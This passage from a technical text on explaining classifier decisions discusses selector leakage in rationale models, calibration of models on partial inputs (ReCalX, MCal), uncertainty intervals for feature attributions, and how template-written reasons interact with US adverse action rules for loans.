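Here z_t is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The λ₁ term penalizes every word kept, and the λ₂ term penalizes every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases. The penalty is 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ for four adjacent words in the middle of a text and 4λ₁ + 8λ₂ for four scattered words.

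The selector is awkward to train because keeping a word is all or nothing. Ordinary training adjusts a network by asking how a tiny change would affect the error, and there is no tiny change between 0 and 1. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector give each possible rationale a probability, and adjust the probabilities. They sample a few rationales, compute the cost of each, and average

cost × (gradient of ln p(z)),

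where p(z) is the probability of the sampled rationale. A step against this average pushes down expensive rationales more than cheap ones, so the cheap ones gain. With few samples the average is noisy. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) trained the same kind of model with the Gumbel trick, which replaces each hard choice with a smooth approximation during training, and chose it for faster and more stable learning.

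Lei and colleagues trained their model on beer reviews to predict ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a model that selected words by attention weight. This is good evidence of plausibility, since it compares the selected words with people's judgments. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) extended the method to select a separate rationale for each class, so that a nurse could also see the best evidence for "not urgent".

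### When the selection gives away the answer

The selector receives the whole text, so it can encode its own prediction in its choice of words. The rationale then hides the basis for the decision, though it looks faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected words. Suppose the selector keeps only a full stop from each review it classifies as positive and only a comma from each it classifies as negative. The predictor soon learns which mark goes with which label. The classifier is then as accurate as the selector, but the reason it gives for every decision is a punctuation mark. Such a rationale would even pass a sufficiency test, because the punctuation mark alone is enough to produce the output.

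The penalties encourage this, because a single full stop is penalized less for length than a four-word phrase that supports the decision, and no rationale is more continuous than a single mark. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to this kind of objective never keeps more than one feature.

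The selector's confidence can leak to the predictor in the same way. If a note has 40 words and the selector keeps one, the position of that word can encode any of 40 probabilities. Keeping the third word might mean 0.9, and keeping the fourth might mean 0.6. Jethani and colleagues show that when there are many features, the choice of features can accurately transmit the selector's uncertainty without the predictor using the features' values. The resulting classifier could be perfectly calibrated even though the selected features don't explain its decisions.

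They also found a less obvious failure, in which the selector uses a feature to choose others and then leaves it out of the rationale. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient with chest pain. The selector can use the blood test to decide which of those two results to keep, and then drop the blood test, even though it mattered for every patient. The predictor can still infer what it needs from which result it receives.

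Their proposed test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with, on average, half of the features removed at random. Because the removal is random, the pattern of missing features carries no information about the class, so the evaluator has to learn from the values that remain. If the features chosen by the selector contain real evidence, the evaluator should do nearly as well on them as the original predictor. Training a new model on the selector's choices would not work as a test, because that model could learn the code too.

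The remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor itself on random selections of features and has the selector choose the features that help that predictor most. BASE-X, the control, uses the same training procedure but lets the selector and predictor adapt to each other. Jethani and colleagues compared both with two earlier methods, L2X and INVASE, on images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
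|---|---|---|
| L2X, keeping one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel 96% of the time, more often than the information in one pixel's value would allow. The evaluator did little better than guessing among ten digits. Its exact score deserves some caution, because it was trained on random selections from 784 pixels, which almost never leave just one. The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is more informative, because they differ only in how the predictor is trained.

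L2X had a similar result on chest X-rays, about half of which showed enlarged hearts. It detected enlarged hearts with 75.0% accuracy, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from the same patches. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best. In artificial data where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always kept that feature, while L2X kept it between 24% and 62% of the time.

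REAL-X can still produce incomplete rationales and miscalibrated confidence, because its selector reads the whole input. Suppose 80% of patients whose notes contain "clammy" are urgent, but in treatment bay 1 the figure is 95%. For a clammy patient in bay 1, the selector may keep only "clammy" because the penalty for a second word is too high. If it keeps "clammy" only for patients in that bay, the predictor outputs 0.80 for a group in which 95% are urgent. The evaluator would not flag this, since "clammy" is real evidence, but the rationale omits the bay and the confidence is 15 points too low. Training on random selections prevents the selector from encoding the answer in its choice of words, but it calibrates the predictor only for random selections. A hospital using such a model would need to recalibrate it on the selector's actual choices.

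### Named features inside a neural network

A neural network turns a note into a long list of internal numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A linear probe is a logistic regression on those numbers. It can be very accurate, but a nurse can't use a reason like "activation 2,071 was high."

A sparse autoencoder tries to convert the activations into features that people can name. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, under a penalty that keeps all but a few at zero for any one note. Researchers then look at the notes in which a feature is active and give it a name. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that puts weight on only a few of these features, which makes it a kind of scorecard:

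log-odds = b + Σ w_j f_j,

where f_j is how active feature j is, w_j is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose a feature named "low blood pressure" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5, one named "seizure" has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2, and b is −2.5. The features contribute 3 and 2, the log-odds are 2.5, and the probability of "urgent" is 0.92. The screen can show two names with their contributions, and the same sum gives the confidence.

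This need not reduce accuracy much. *XNNTab*, which builds its classifier on sparse autoencoder features, came within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network on all seven of its data sets. But a sparse autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so it can't add information that a plain probe lacks, and it may lose some. At best it makes the useful information easier to find when there are few labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for language models on 113 data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tried small samples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data, and found no consistent advantage over plain probes. The main reason to use sparse probes is therefore that their features have names, so it matters that the names are right.

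A feature's name can be wrong even when its weight is correct. The feature called "low blood pressure" may respond to any blood pressure reading, or to the phrase "treatment bay 1", which often appears in the same notes. Its weight and the probability would stay the same, and only the sentence shown to the nurse would be false. A reviewer who reads only the notes that activate the feature most strongly can easily miss this, because those notes may all describe patients with very low pressure while something else triggers the weaker activations.

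Checking a feature's name requires new notes, including some where the feature is only slightly active or inactive. If a feature named "low blood pressure" is active in 100 notes and only 60 of them mention low blood pressure, the name is too narrow. If the feature is inactive in many notes that do mention it, the name is too broad. One can also change only the blood pressure in a note, from 68/40 to 120/80, and see whether the feature's activity falls.

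In a concept bottleneck, people first name the concepts and label examples of each. The network learns to predict those concepts, and a simple classifier makes the decision from the predictions alone. A nurse who sees a prediction of 0.9 for "low blood pressure" can correct it to 0 and get a new decision. Labelled data supports each name, but the predictions can still leak other information, much as a selector's choices can. If the two stages train together, 0.91 might come to mean "low blood pressure, bay 1" and 0.93 "low blood pressure, bay 2". Rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 prevents most of this leakage. It also removes real uncertainty about the concepts, so a drop in accuracy after rounding is a reason to look for leakage but doesn't prove it.

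With either kind of feature, it matters whether the simple classifier makes the decision or is only used to interpret it. If a hospital uses the sparse probe's output, the listed features produced the decision. If it uses the original network's output and runs a probe alongside, the probe shows only that the network's activations contain information about blood pressure. To find out whether the network used that information, one has to remove the feature from the activations and rerun the rest of the network.

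## How calibration affects attributions, and how sure an attribution is

Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all compare the model's outputs on altered notes. If the model's probabilities for those notes are wrong, the attributions can mislead, even when the probability on the nurse's screen is well calibrated.

Suppose a screen shows "urgent, 99%, low blood pressure 0.14 ± 0.05", and the software's vendor calls this a calibrated explanation. The vendor may mean only that about 99 in 100 decisions made at 99% are right. It may mean that the model's probabilities are also calibrated on partial inputs (notes with some features removed or replaced). In that case, if the model returns 0.85 for notes without a blood pressure reading, 85% of those patients should be urgent. Or it may mean that intervals like this one, from 0.09 to 0.19, contain the correct attribution in a stated share of cases,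 such as 95%.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A hospital that checks calibration on complete notes doesn't learn whether the model is calibrated on incomplete ones. Even if a model is calibrated on every partial input, KernelSHAP can estimate the Shapley values poorly when it is run on too small a sample.

A 95% interval for an attribution also has no meaning unless we specify the value it is supposed to contain. Doctors eventually learn whether a patient was urgent, but they never observe a true weight for her blood pressure, such as 0.14. The interval can only be right or wrong about something that could be calculated, such as the value the same method would give with unlimited model calls.

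### Information and calibration error

Decker and colleagues show how miscalibration on partial inputs distorts the importance of features across a whole population. They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the fall in average log loss when the model sees those features instead of a blank input. They prove that

predictive power of S = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using one set of probabilities when another is true. The first term, the baseline bias, compares the model's output on a blank input with the actual class frequencies. I is the mutual information, or how much the model's output on S reveals about the right class. CE is the calibration error on inputs that keep only S, also measured as extra log loss.

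For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients are urgent and the model returns 0.5 for a blank note, so the baseline bias is zero. Half of the patients have low blood pressure, and half have a fast pulse. Given only the blood pressure, the model returns 0.95 if the blood pressure is low and 0.05 if it isn't, but the true shares of urgent patients are 80% and 20%. Given only the pulse, the model returns 0.70 if the pulse is fast and 0.30 if it isn't, and both match the true shares.

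| What the model sees | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure only | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.053 |
| Pulse only | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |

Blood pressure carries more than twice as much information as pulse, but it has less predictive power because the model is overconfident when given blood pressure alone. Recalibrating the model on such inputs would reverse the ranking.

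The baseline bias is the same for every set of features, so it can't change the ranking, but it can make useless features look useful. If the model returned 0.1 for a blank note, the bias would be 0.51. A feature with no information would have a predictive power of 0.51 if including it moved the output back to 0.5.

### ReCalX

Ordinary temperature scaling fits one temperature on complete inputs. Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which divides the range from no features removed to all features removed into ten equal bins and fits a separate temperature for each. For each bin, it takes 200 held-out inputs, makes ten randomly altered versions of each, and finds the temperature that minimises log loss against the true labels on these 2,000 partial inputs. When an explanation method later runs the model on a partial input, ReCalX applies the temperature for the share of features missing.

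In the hospital example, "blood pressure only" and "pulse only" have the same share of features removed, so they must share a temperature. The best shared temperature is about 1.9. It turns 0.95 into 0.83 and 0.70 into 0.61, giving a predictive power of 0.190 for blood pressure and 0.065 for pulse. The ranking is now right, but the pulse probabilities, which were correct before, are now too close to 0.5.

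Decker and colleagues tested two neural networks on four tabular data sets, replacing missing values with the average, and four image classifiers on ImageNet, replacing missing regions with zeros or a blur. They measured calibration error on at least 5,000 unseen inputs. These are four of the sixteen results for the maximum error across levels of removal:

| Model and data | Original | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
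|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, images with zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ResNet50, images with zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Simple network, electricity data | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

ReCalX lowered the maximum error in all sixteen comparisons, by 7% to 97%. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it in nine, probably because some models are underconfident on complete inputs and overconfident on partial ones. A temperature below 1 corrects the underconfidence but worsens the overconfidence. Error usually grew as more features were removed, but ResNet50 with removed features set to zero had its largest error when only a few were missing. Trusting a model less as more features are missing would therefore not work for every model.

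These figures may understate the problem. They pool all the partial inputs at the same level of removal, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, just as they can within the bins of an ECE. A model could be overconfident with only the blood pressure and underconfident with only the pulse, yet look calibrated when the two cases are pooled. A temperature also can't move a two-class probability across 0.5. The "either" and "both" models return 0.02 for a blank note, and no temperature can raise that to 0.74, which is the right answer if 74% of patients are urgent.

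### Did the explanations improve?

Decker and colleagues tested whether ReCalX identified more informative features by averaging Shapley values over 1,000 cases, removing the features with the highest averages and retraining the model without them. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% when it came from the original model. On the four data sets shown in the main paper, removing the features that ReCalX ranked highest raised the loss more wherever the two rankings differed.

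This is good evidence that the ReCalX ranking finds features informative about the outcome. It is weaker evidence about which features the original model used, because the retrained model can use features that the original did not.

ReCalX also made explanations more stable when the input changed slightly. For one image classifier, DenseNet121, the average change in KernelSHAP's attributions fell from 1.465 to 1.125 on the paper's scale. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a method that returned the same attributions for every patient would also be perfectly stable.

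*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, compared explanations of 200 images with the regions that people consider important. For DenseNet, the rank correlation between Shapley values and people's attention rose from 0.164 to 0.240 with calibration, and the share of positive attribution inside a box drawn around the object rose from 36.2% to 38.2%. Both figures measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the model.

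### A bound that rules nothing out

The decomposition concerns averages over a population, but a nurse wants to know about one patient. For individual explanations, Decker and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

Here φ is the list of attributions for d features, φ* is the list that a perfectly calibrated model would give, and C is the largest calibration error over the feature sets that the method evaluates. The left side is the average squared difference between φ and φ* per feature.

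At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9. But a Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and their squared difference is at most 4. As printed, the bound therefore holds for any two lists of Shapley values, however badly calibrated the model is. The second term falls below 4 only at confidence levels below 86.5%. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.1 per feature would mean accepting a confidence of about 0.001%.

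Better calibration doesn't reduce the second term of the bound, because C does not appear in it. If C were zero, φ and φ* would be identical, but the bound would still allow a squared difference of 4.9.

The first term gives a useful limit on the average error over all patients. Pinsker's inequality implies that the average squared error in each probability is at most C/2. A leave-one-out value is the difference between two probabilities, and the squared error of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared errors. So the average squared error of the attribution is at most 2 × (C/2 + C/2) = 2C. Shapley values are averages of such differences, so the same limit applies to them.

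If the vision transformer's reported maximum held for every set of features, ReCalX would lower the limit on the typical error from 0.72 with the original model to about 0.12. The limit remains loose for individual patients. It guarantees only that no more than 5% of them have an average squared error above 40C, which is 0.31 with ReCalX. That is equivalent to an error of 0.56 in every attribution.

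### Whether this still explains the original model

Suppose the "either" and "both" models are overconfident on partial notes, and software applies a temperature of 2 to those notes but not to the complete note.

| | "Either", original | "Either", recalibrated | "Both", original | "Both", recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One sign | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
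| Neither sign | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Leave-one-out, each sign | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.865 |
| Shapley, each sign | 0.485 | 0.43 | 0.485 | 0.43 |

In the "either" model, the leave-one-out value of each sign rises from 0.02 to 0.14, although the model's parameters do not change. It is therefore unclear which value describes the model.

The argument for 0.14 is that the model has probably seen few notes with words cut out, so its 0.97 for such a note is a poor estimate of the patient's chance of being urgent. If 85% of these patients are urgent, 0.14 is the correct measure of how much the missing sign adds to that chance. Recalibration also keeps the classes in the same order for every partial input and loses no information, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse it.

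However, the hospital's computer really would return 0.97 if the cuff failed and sent no reading. The model barely reacts to missing evidence, which is a fault a developer may want to know about, and recalibration makes it harder to see. ReCalX also learns its temperatures from the true labels, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using correct answers in tests of faithfulness applies here.

Recalibration can produce an attribution for a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the note also states the day of the week, which the "either" model does not use. Deleting it leaves the model's output at 0.99, but the note is now a partial input, so the software applies the temperature of 2 and gets 0.91. The day of the week therefore receives an attribution of 0.08, more than half that of a seizure. In a 40-word note this would not happen with leave-one-out, because ReCalX puts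 the complete note and a note with one word missing in the same bin. Shapley values also use notes with many words missing, so an unused word can still receive some attribution whenever adding it moves a note into another bin.

An attribution should explain the function that produces the numbers on the screen. If the hospital applies the same temperatures to notes that arrive incomplete, 0.14 describes its system faithfully. If it uses the original model, 0.14 describes a different model that makes the same decisions, and the screen should display 0.02 or label the attribution with the model it describes.

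### Recalibrating towards the model's own decisions

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct partial inputs without using true labels. They describe a classifier that finds a tumour in a complete brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. They call this kind of systematic shift missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class on complete and masked inputs.

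MCal replaces the model's raw scores z for a masked input with Wz + b. It sets the matrix W and the vector b so that the new prediction matches the class the model predicted for the complete input. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class. Like ReCalX, it works better with a separate correction for each level of removal.

The two methods therefore calibrate to different targets. After ReCalX, a score of 0.30 on a partial note should mean that 30% of such patients are urgent. After MCal, the same score should mean that the model would choose "urgent" for 30% of such notes if it saw them complete. MCal's target seems better suited to faithfulness because it depends only on the model's decisions, whether or not they are correct.

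But MCal can also reduce real effects. Suppose the "both" model returns 0.02 for notes in which one sign is missing, and 30% of those notes were "urgent" when complete. MCal learns to return 0.30 for them. If the complete note stays at 0.99, the leave-one-out value falls from 0.97 to 0.69. The original drop wasn't a bias, because the "both" model requires both signs to return "urgent".

Sridhar and colleagues prove that fitting W and b is a convex problem, so the software can't get stuck on a solution that is best only among nearby solutions. They describe this as a guarantee of stability and quality, but it applies to the fitting and doesn't imply that the resulting attributions are closer to any correct value.

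The tests of MCal covered medical images, medical exam questions and tabular health data. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model scored better on sufficiency, which measures how much the predicted class's probability falls when only the named features remain. This result is hard to interpret because MCal is trained to bring the model's outputs on masked inputs back to the original class, so the score can improve even if the list of features stays the same. Scoring the old and new lists on the same model would show whether the lists themselves had improved.

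### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, a method by Helena Löfström and colleagues (2024), uses Venn-Abers prediction to put an interval around each weight. It computes the pair of Venn-Abers probabilities for both the original record and altered versions of it.

Suppose the patient's own pair is 0.80 and 0.88, which merges to 0.81. The software replaces her low blood pressure with other values that occur in the data, keeps the rest of her record the same, and computes a pair for each altered record. If the pairs average 0.40 and 0.50, with a merged probability of 0.45, blood pressure gets a weight of 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. Subtracting 0.50 and 0.40 from 0.81 gives an interval for that weight from 0.31 to 0.41. The software then does the same for the next feature.

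The method can also report the probability for an altered record, as in "with normal blood pressure, the probability would be 0.45, between 0.40 and 0.50". This is probably more useful to a nurse than the weight, because it states what the patient's record is being compared with.

Using other real values instead of blanks keeps the altered records fairly close to the model's training data. But the Venn-Abers fit uses unaltered records, so its probabilities for altered ones may be miscalibrated. For example, a 30-year-old's record with an 80-year-old's blood pressure may be unlike any record in the held-out data.

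The interval from 0.31 to 0.41 also has no guaranteed coverage rate. The Venn-Abers theorem doesn't guarantee that a patient's true probability lies between the two values of her pair, and it doesn't apply to software-generated records or to the difference between two probabilities. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the patient's own probability. Allowing for both pairs would widen it to between 0.30 and 0.48.

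Löfström and colleagues evaluated the method on 25 benchmark data sets and reported that it was fast, stable and robust. These properties make the weights repeatable, whereas LIME's list of features can change between runs. The results don't show that the intervals contain a correct weight 95% of the time, or at any other rate.

### Bayesian intervals

Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021). These versions treat the coefficients of the linear fit as uncertain and return an interval for each one, which narrows as the sample grows. The target is the coefficient that the same method would reach with an unlimited number of altered notes. One can approximate this target by running the method again with a very large sample, then test the intervals by counting how often they contain the new result.

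Such an interval measures only sampling noise. Suppose one estimates the "either" model's Shapley values by adding the signs in random orders. With 100 orders, the 95% interval is about 0.485 ± 0.09, and with 10,000 it is about 0.485 ± 0.009. The "both" model gives almost the same intervals, so using more orders doesn't help tell the two models apart.

LIME's target also depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. With enough altered notes, the intervals for two settings would not overlap, even though each would contain its own target.

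### Conformal explanations

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) offers a guarantee about the list of features instead of their weights. The features kept in the list should be enough to preserve the model's decision, with an error rate that the user chooses.

For each held-out image, the method finds the highest threshold at which the features scoring above it still produce the original class on their own. It then picks a single threshold low enough for nearly all of these images and applies it to new ones. If the user accepts a 10% error rate, the threshold should be low enough for about 90% of images. Running the model on the kept features shows whether they produce the original class, so the method needs no correct explanations to learn from. Alkhatib and Lowry point out that earlier methods for measuring an explanation's uncertainty did need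 them.

The printed formula is slightly too lenient. With nine held-out images and a 10% error rate, it picks the second-lowest of their nine thresholds. A new image's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chosen threshold works for only 80% of new images. The lowest threshold would give the intended 90%. With 999 held-out images, the shortfall is 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters in practice.

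A more serious problem is that adding features can reverse a decision. Suppose a model returns "urgent" for "seizing" alone, but not for "seizing" together with "has since recovered". Lowering the threshold may add the second phrase to the list. The full list is then not enough for "urgent", even though it contains a feature that is.

Meeting the guarantee is also little evidence that the scores are good. Alkhatib and Lowry note that a method scoring features at random can meet it by keeping nearly the entire image, so they also compare methods by how short their lists are. Across six image data sets and five explanation methods, FastSHAP, a trained network that estimates Shapley values, gave the best combination of short lists and preserved decisions. Grouping pixels into patches worked better than scoring them one by one.

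A simpler check for a single patient is to run the model once on only the features the software is about to display and see whether the decision stays the same. The result applies to that patient, whereas a 90% guarantee covers patients in general.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it guarantees or estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ReCalX | A limit on the average error of Shapley values, if calibration error is low for every set of features | The error for one patient |
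| MCal | The best linear correction of the model's scores for the fitting data | Whether the attributions improve |
| Calibrated Explanations | One calibrated probability in each pair, for unaltered records | How often the interval around a weight is right |
| Bayesian LIME and SHAP | The range of values the same method might reach with unlimited altered inputs | Whether the method answers the user's question |
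| Conformal explainers | A list that contains enough features to preserve the decision, at a chosen rate | The size of any weight, and whether the whole list preserves the decision |

All five methods treat the trained model as fixed. If a hospital retrained its model on a different sample of past patients, the weight of blood pressure might move well outside any of these intervals, especially if the model could use pulse instead. One could estimate this variation by training 100 models on resampled records and reporting the range of their attributions. A medical researcher who wants to learn from the model which signs matter needs this range, because a narrow interval from a single model would give her false confidence. A nurse who wants to know why this computer flagged this patient doesn't, because the hospital runs only one model.

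## Reasons written from templates and how readers take them

Most people who get a reason from a classifier see a sentence that software has written from a template, such as "urgent (99%) because of low blood pressure", rather than the attributions themselves. The sentence can be false even when the confidence and attributions behind it are correct.

### From an attribution to a sentence

To set up such a template, a developer chooses a baseline, ranks the features by attribution, keeps the top few, writes a phrase for each, and decides where to state the confidence. Any of these steps can introduce an error.

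Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns $50,000. Applicants it barely approves earn $45,000 on average, and its profile of a very good customer has an income of $80,000. If the software uses the very good customer as the baseline, her income counts towards the refusal and the template prints "insufficient income". If it uses the barely approved applicants, her income counts in her favour. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, but the printed reason doesn't include the baseline, so she will probably conclude that she earns too little to get a loan.

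Software that ranks attributions by size and ignores their sign can give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose a long credit history lowers an applicant's log-odds of default by 1.2 and high card balances raise them by 0.9. The credit history ranks first, so the template prints "declined because of length of credit history", naming the factor that helped the applicant most. The ranking should include only features that pushed towards the decision.

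If the software has dropped many smaller factors from the list, "the reasons were A and B" is false, but "the two largest of many reasons were A and B" can be true.

The software takes its phrases from a table written in advance. A table that turns every blood pressure reading into "low blood pressure" would be correct for the seizing patient in Delaunay's audit, whose reading was 68/40, but wrong for a patient whose high reading of 190/110 made the model return "urgent". The software therefore has to choose the phrase using the feature's value as well as its name.

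The template should also put the confidence next to the decision, as in "urgent (99%) because of low blood pressure". If the sentence reads "urgent because of low blood pressure (99%)", a nurse could take 99% as the chance that low blood pressure was the reason.

### Three wordings for one note

"Because of" can mean several different things about the model. The invented note with low blood pressure and a seizure shows how much these meanings differ. As before, the "either" model returns "urgent" if at least one of the signs is present, while the "both" model does so only if both are.

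| Sentence on the screen | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|
| "Low blood pressure contributed most." | Tied with the seizure | Tied with the seizure |
| "Without low blood pressure, the decision would have been different." | False: "urgent" stays at 0.97 | True: "urgent" falls to 0.02 |
| "Low blood pressure alone was enough." | True: 0.97 | False: 0.02 |

Each sign has a Shapley value of 0.485 in both models, so "contributed most" is not strictly true of either sign. Software that sorts the list will still put one of them on top, perhaps because it comes first in the note. Changing the sentence to "nothing contributed more than low blood pressure" makes it true, but it is then true of both models and doesn't help a nurse who wants to know what happens if the cuff slipped.

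The sentence beginning "without low blood pressure" answers her question as long as it also states what replaces the reading, because a real model might respond differently to a missing reading and a normal one. The sentence also needs to be about the decision rather than the confidence. In the "either" model, removing the low reading lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.97, so "the confidence would have been lower" is true even though the decision stays the same.

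Software can check these sentences before it prints them. It runs the model once on the note without low blood pressure and once on a note with low blood pressure as the only sign. For the "either" model it could then print "low blood pressure or the seizure would have been enough", and for the "both" model "it took both signs together". Four reasons have 16 combinations, and running the fastest model in Delaunay's audit on all of them would take about 0.4 seconds at its peak rate.

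A template with a slot for only one feature can't express the reason for some decisions. Suppose a model returns "urgent" when at least two of three signs are present, and a patient has all three. No sign is enough alone, and removing any one leaves the decision unchanged. "Without A, the decision would have been different" and "A was enough" are therefore both false for every sign, although each has a third of the Shapley total. The accurate sentence is "any two of these three signs would have been enough".

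### What a refused borrower must be told

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires a lender in the United States that refuses a loan application to send the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice either gives the reasons or explains that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

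The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In the terms used earlier, the law requires faithfulness, and plausibility is not a substitute.

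The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. It doesn't require a lender to explain how a factor counted, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter phrase can be false in fewer ways, but the applicant has to work out for herself that her residence was too short.

An attribution can also describe the wrong part of the process. If a loan officer refuses an application that passed the lender's scoring model, the CFPB says the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same factors. If an automatic rule refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. In both cases, a list of Shapley values from the model would be misleading, even if the software computed them accurately.

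Many lenders start from the CFPB's sample forms, which are templates with lists of stock reasons. In its commentary on the forms, the CFPB warns that ticking the closest reason on the list isn't enough if the lender didn't actually use that factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. His credit score was strong and his current income was sufficient, but the bank doubted that the income would continue. It asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal said no, because the amount of income was not the problem, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. A model with a single "income"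 feature tied to one phrase would make the same mistake every time.

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders using AI or complex credit models not to rely on the sample checklist when its reasons did not match the actual reasons for a decision. The agency withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with an earlier one on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons.

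A later rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amended the regulation on three subjects, none of which was adverse action notices. The best-known change removes liability for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported that a lawsuit against the rule was still under way in August. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this works mainly against deliberate unequal treatment, which remains illegal.

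### How lenders pick the principal reasons

The regulation lets the lender choose how to select the reasons. The CFPB gives two example methods for scoring systems. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

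The two examples can produce different notices. Here is an invented applicant at a bank where most people pass comfortably:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 33 |
| Card balances | 20 | 32 | 45 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 10 | 18 | 20 |

She loses most on credit history (15 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on card balances (25 points) when compared with all applicants. The law permits either comparison, so a bank that gives only one reason determines which one she reads by choosing the comparison. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) introduces its list with "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were". That wording suits a comparison with the average of all applicants. A bank that compares her with people who just passed could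 describe its comparison more exactly.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. For more complicated models, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then computes Shapley values for the log-odds of default, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline, and names the factors with the largest values.

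To see what this procedure assumes, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite it as a score for notices. They replace various groups of the applicant's factors with the baseline values and record how far the log-odds of default fall. A notice scores well if replacing more of the factors it names tends to produce a larger fall. With suitable weights on the groups, this score ranks all notices of the same length exactly as the bank's procedure does, so justifying the procedure means justifying each part of the score, including the baseline values and the weights.

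They find good reasons to set the baseline near the line between approval and refusal. A notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's examples uses people at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also needs to know where she fell short of the standard, not how she differs from an ideal customer. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a baseline, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

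The argument seems right, but it leaves more than one possible baseline. Some people just above the line have long credit histories and high balances, and others have short histories and low balances. The reason given can be her history if she is compared with the first group, or her balances if she is compared with the second.

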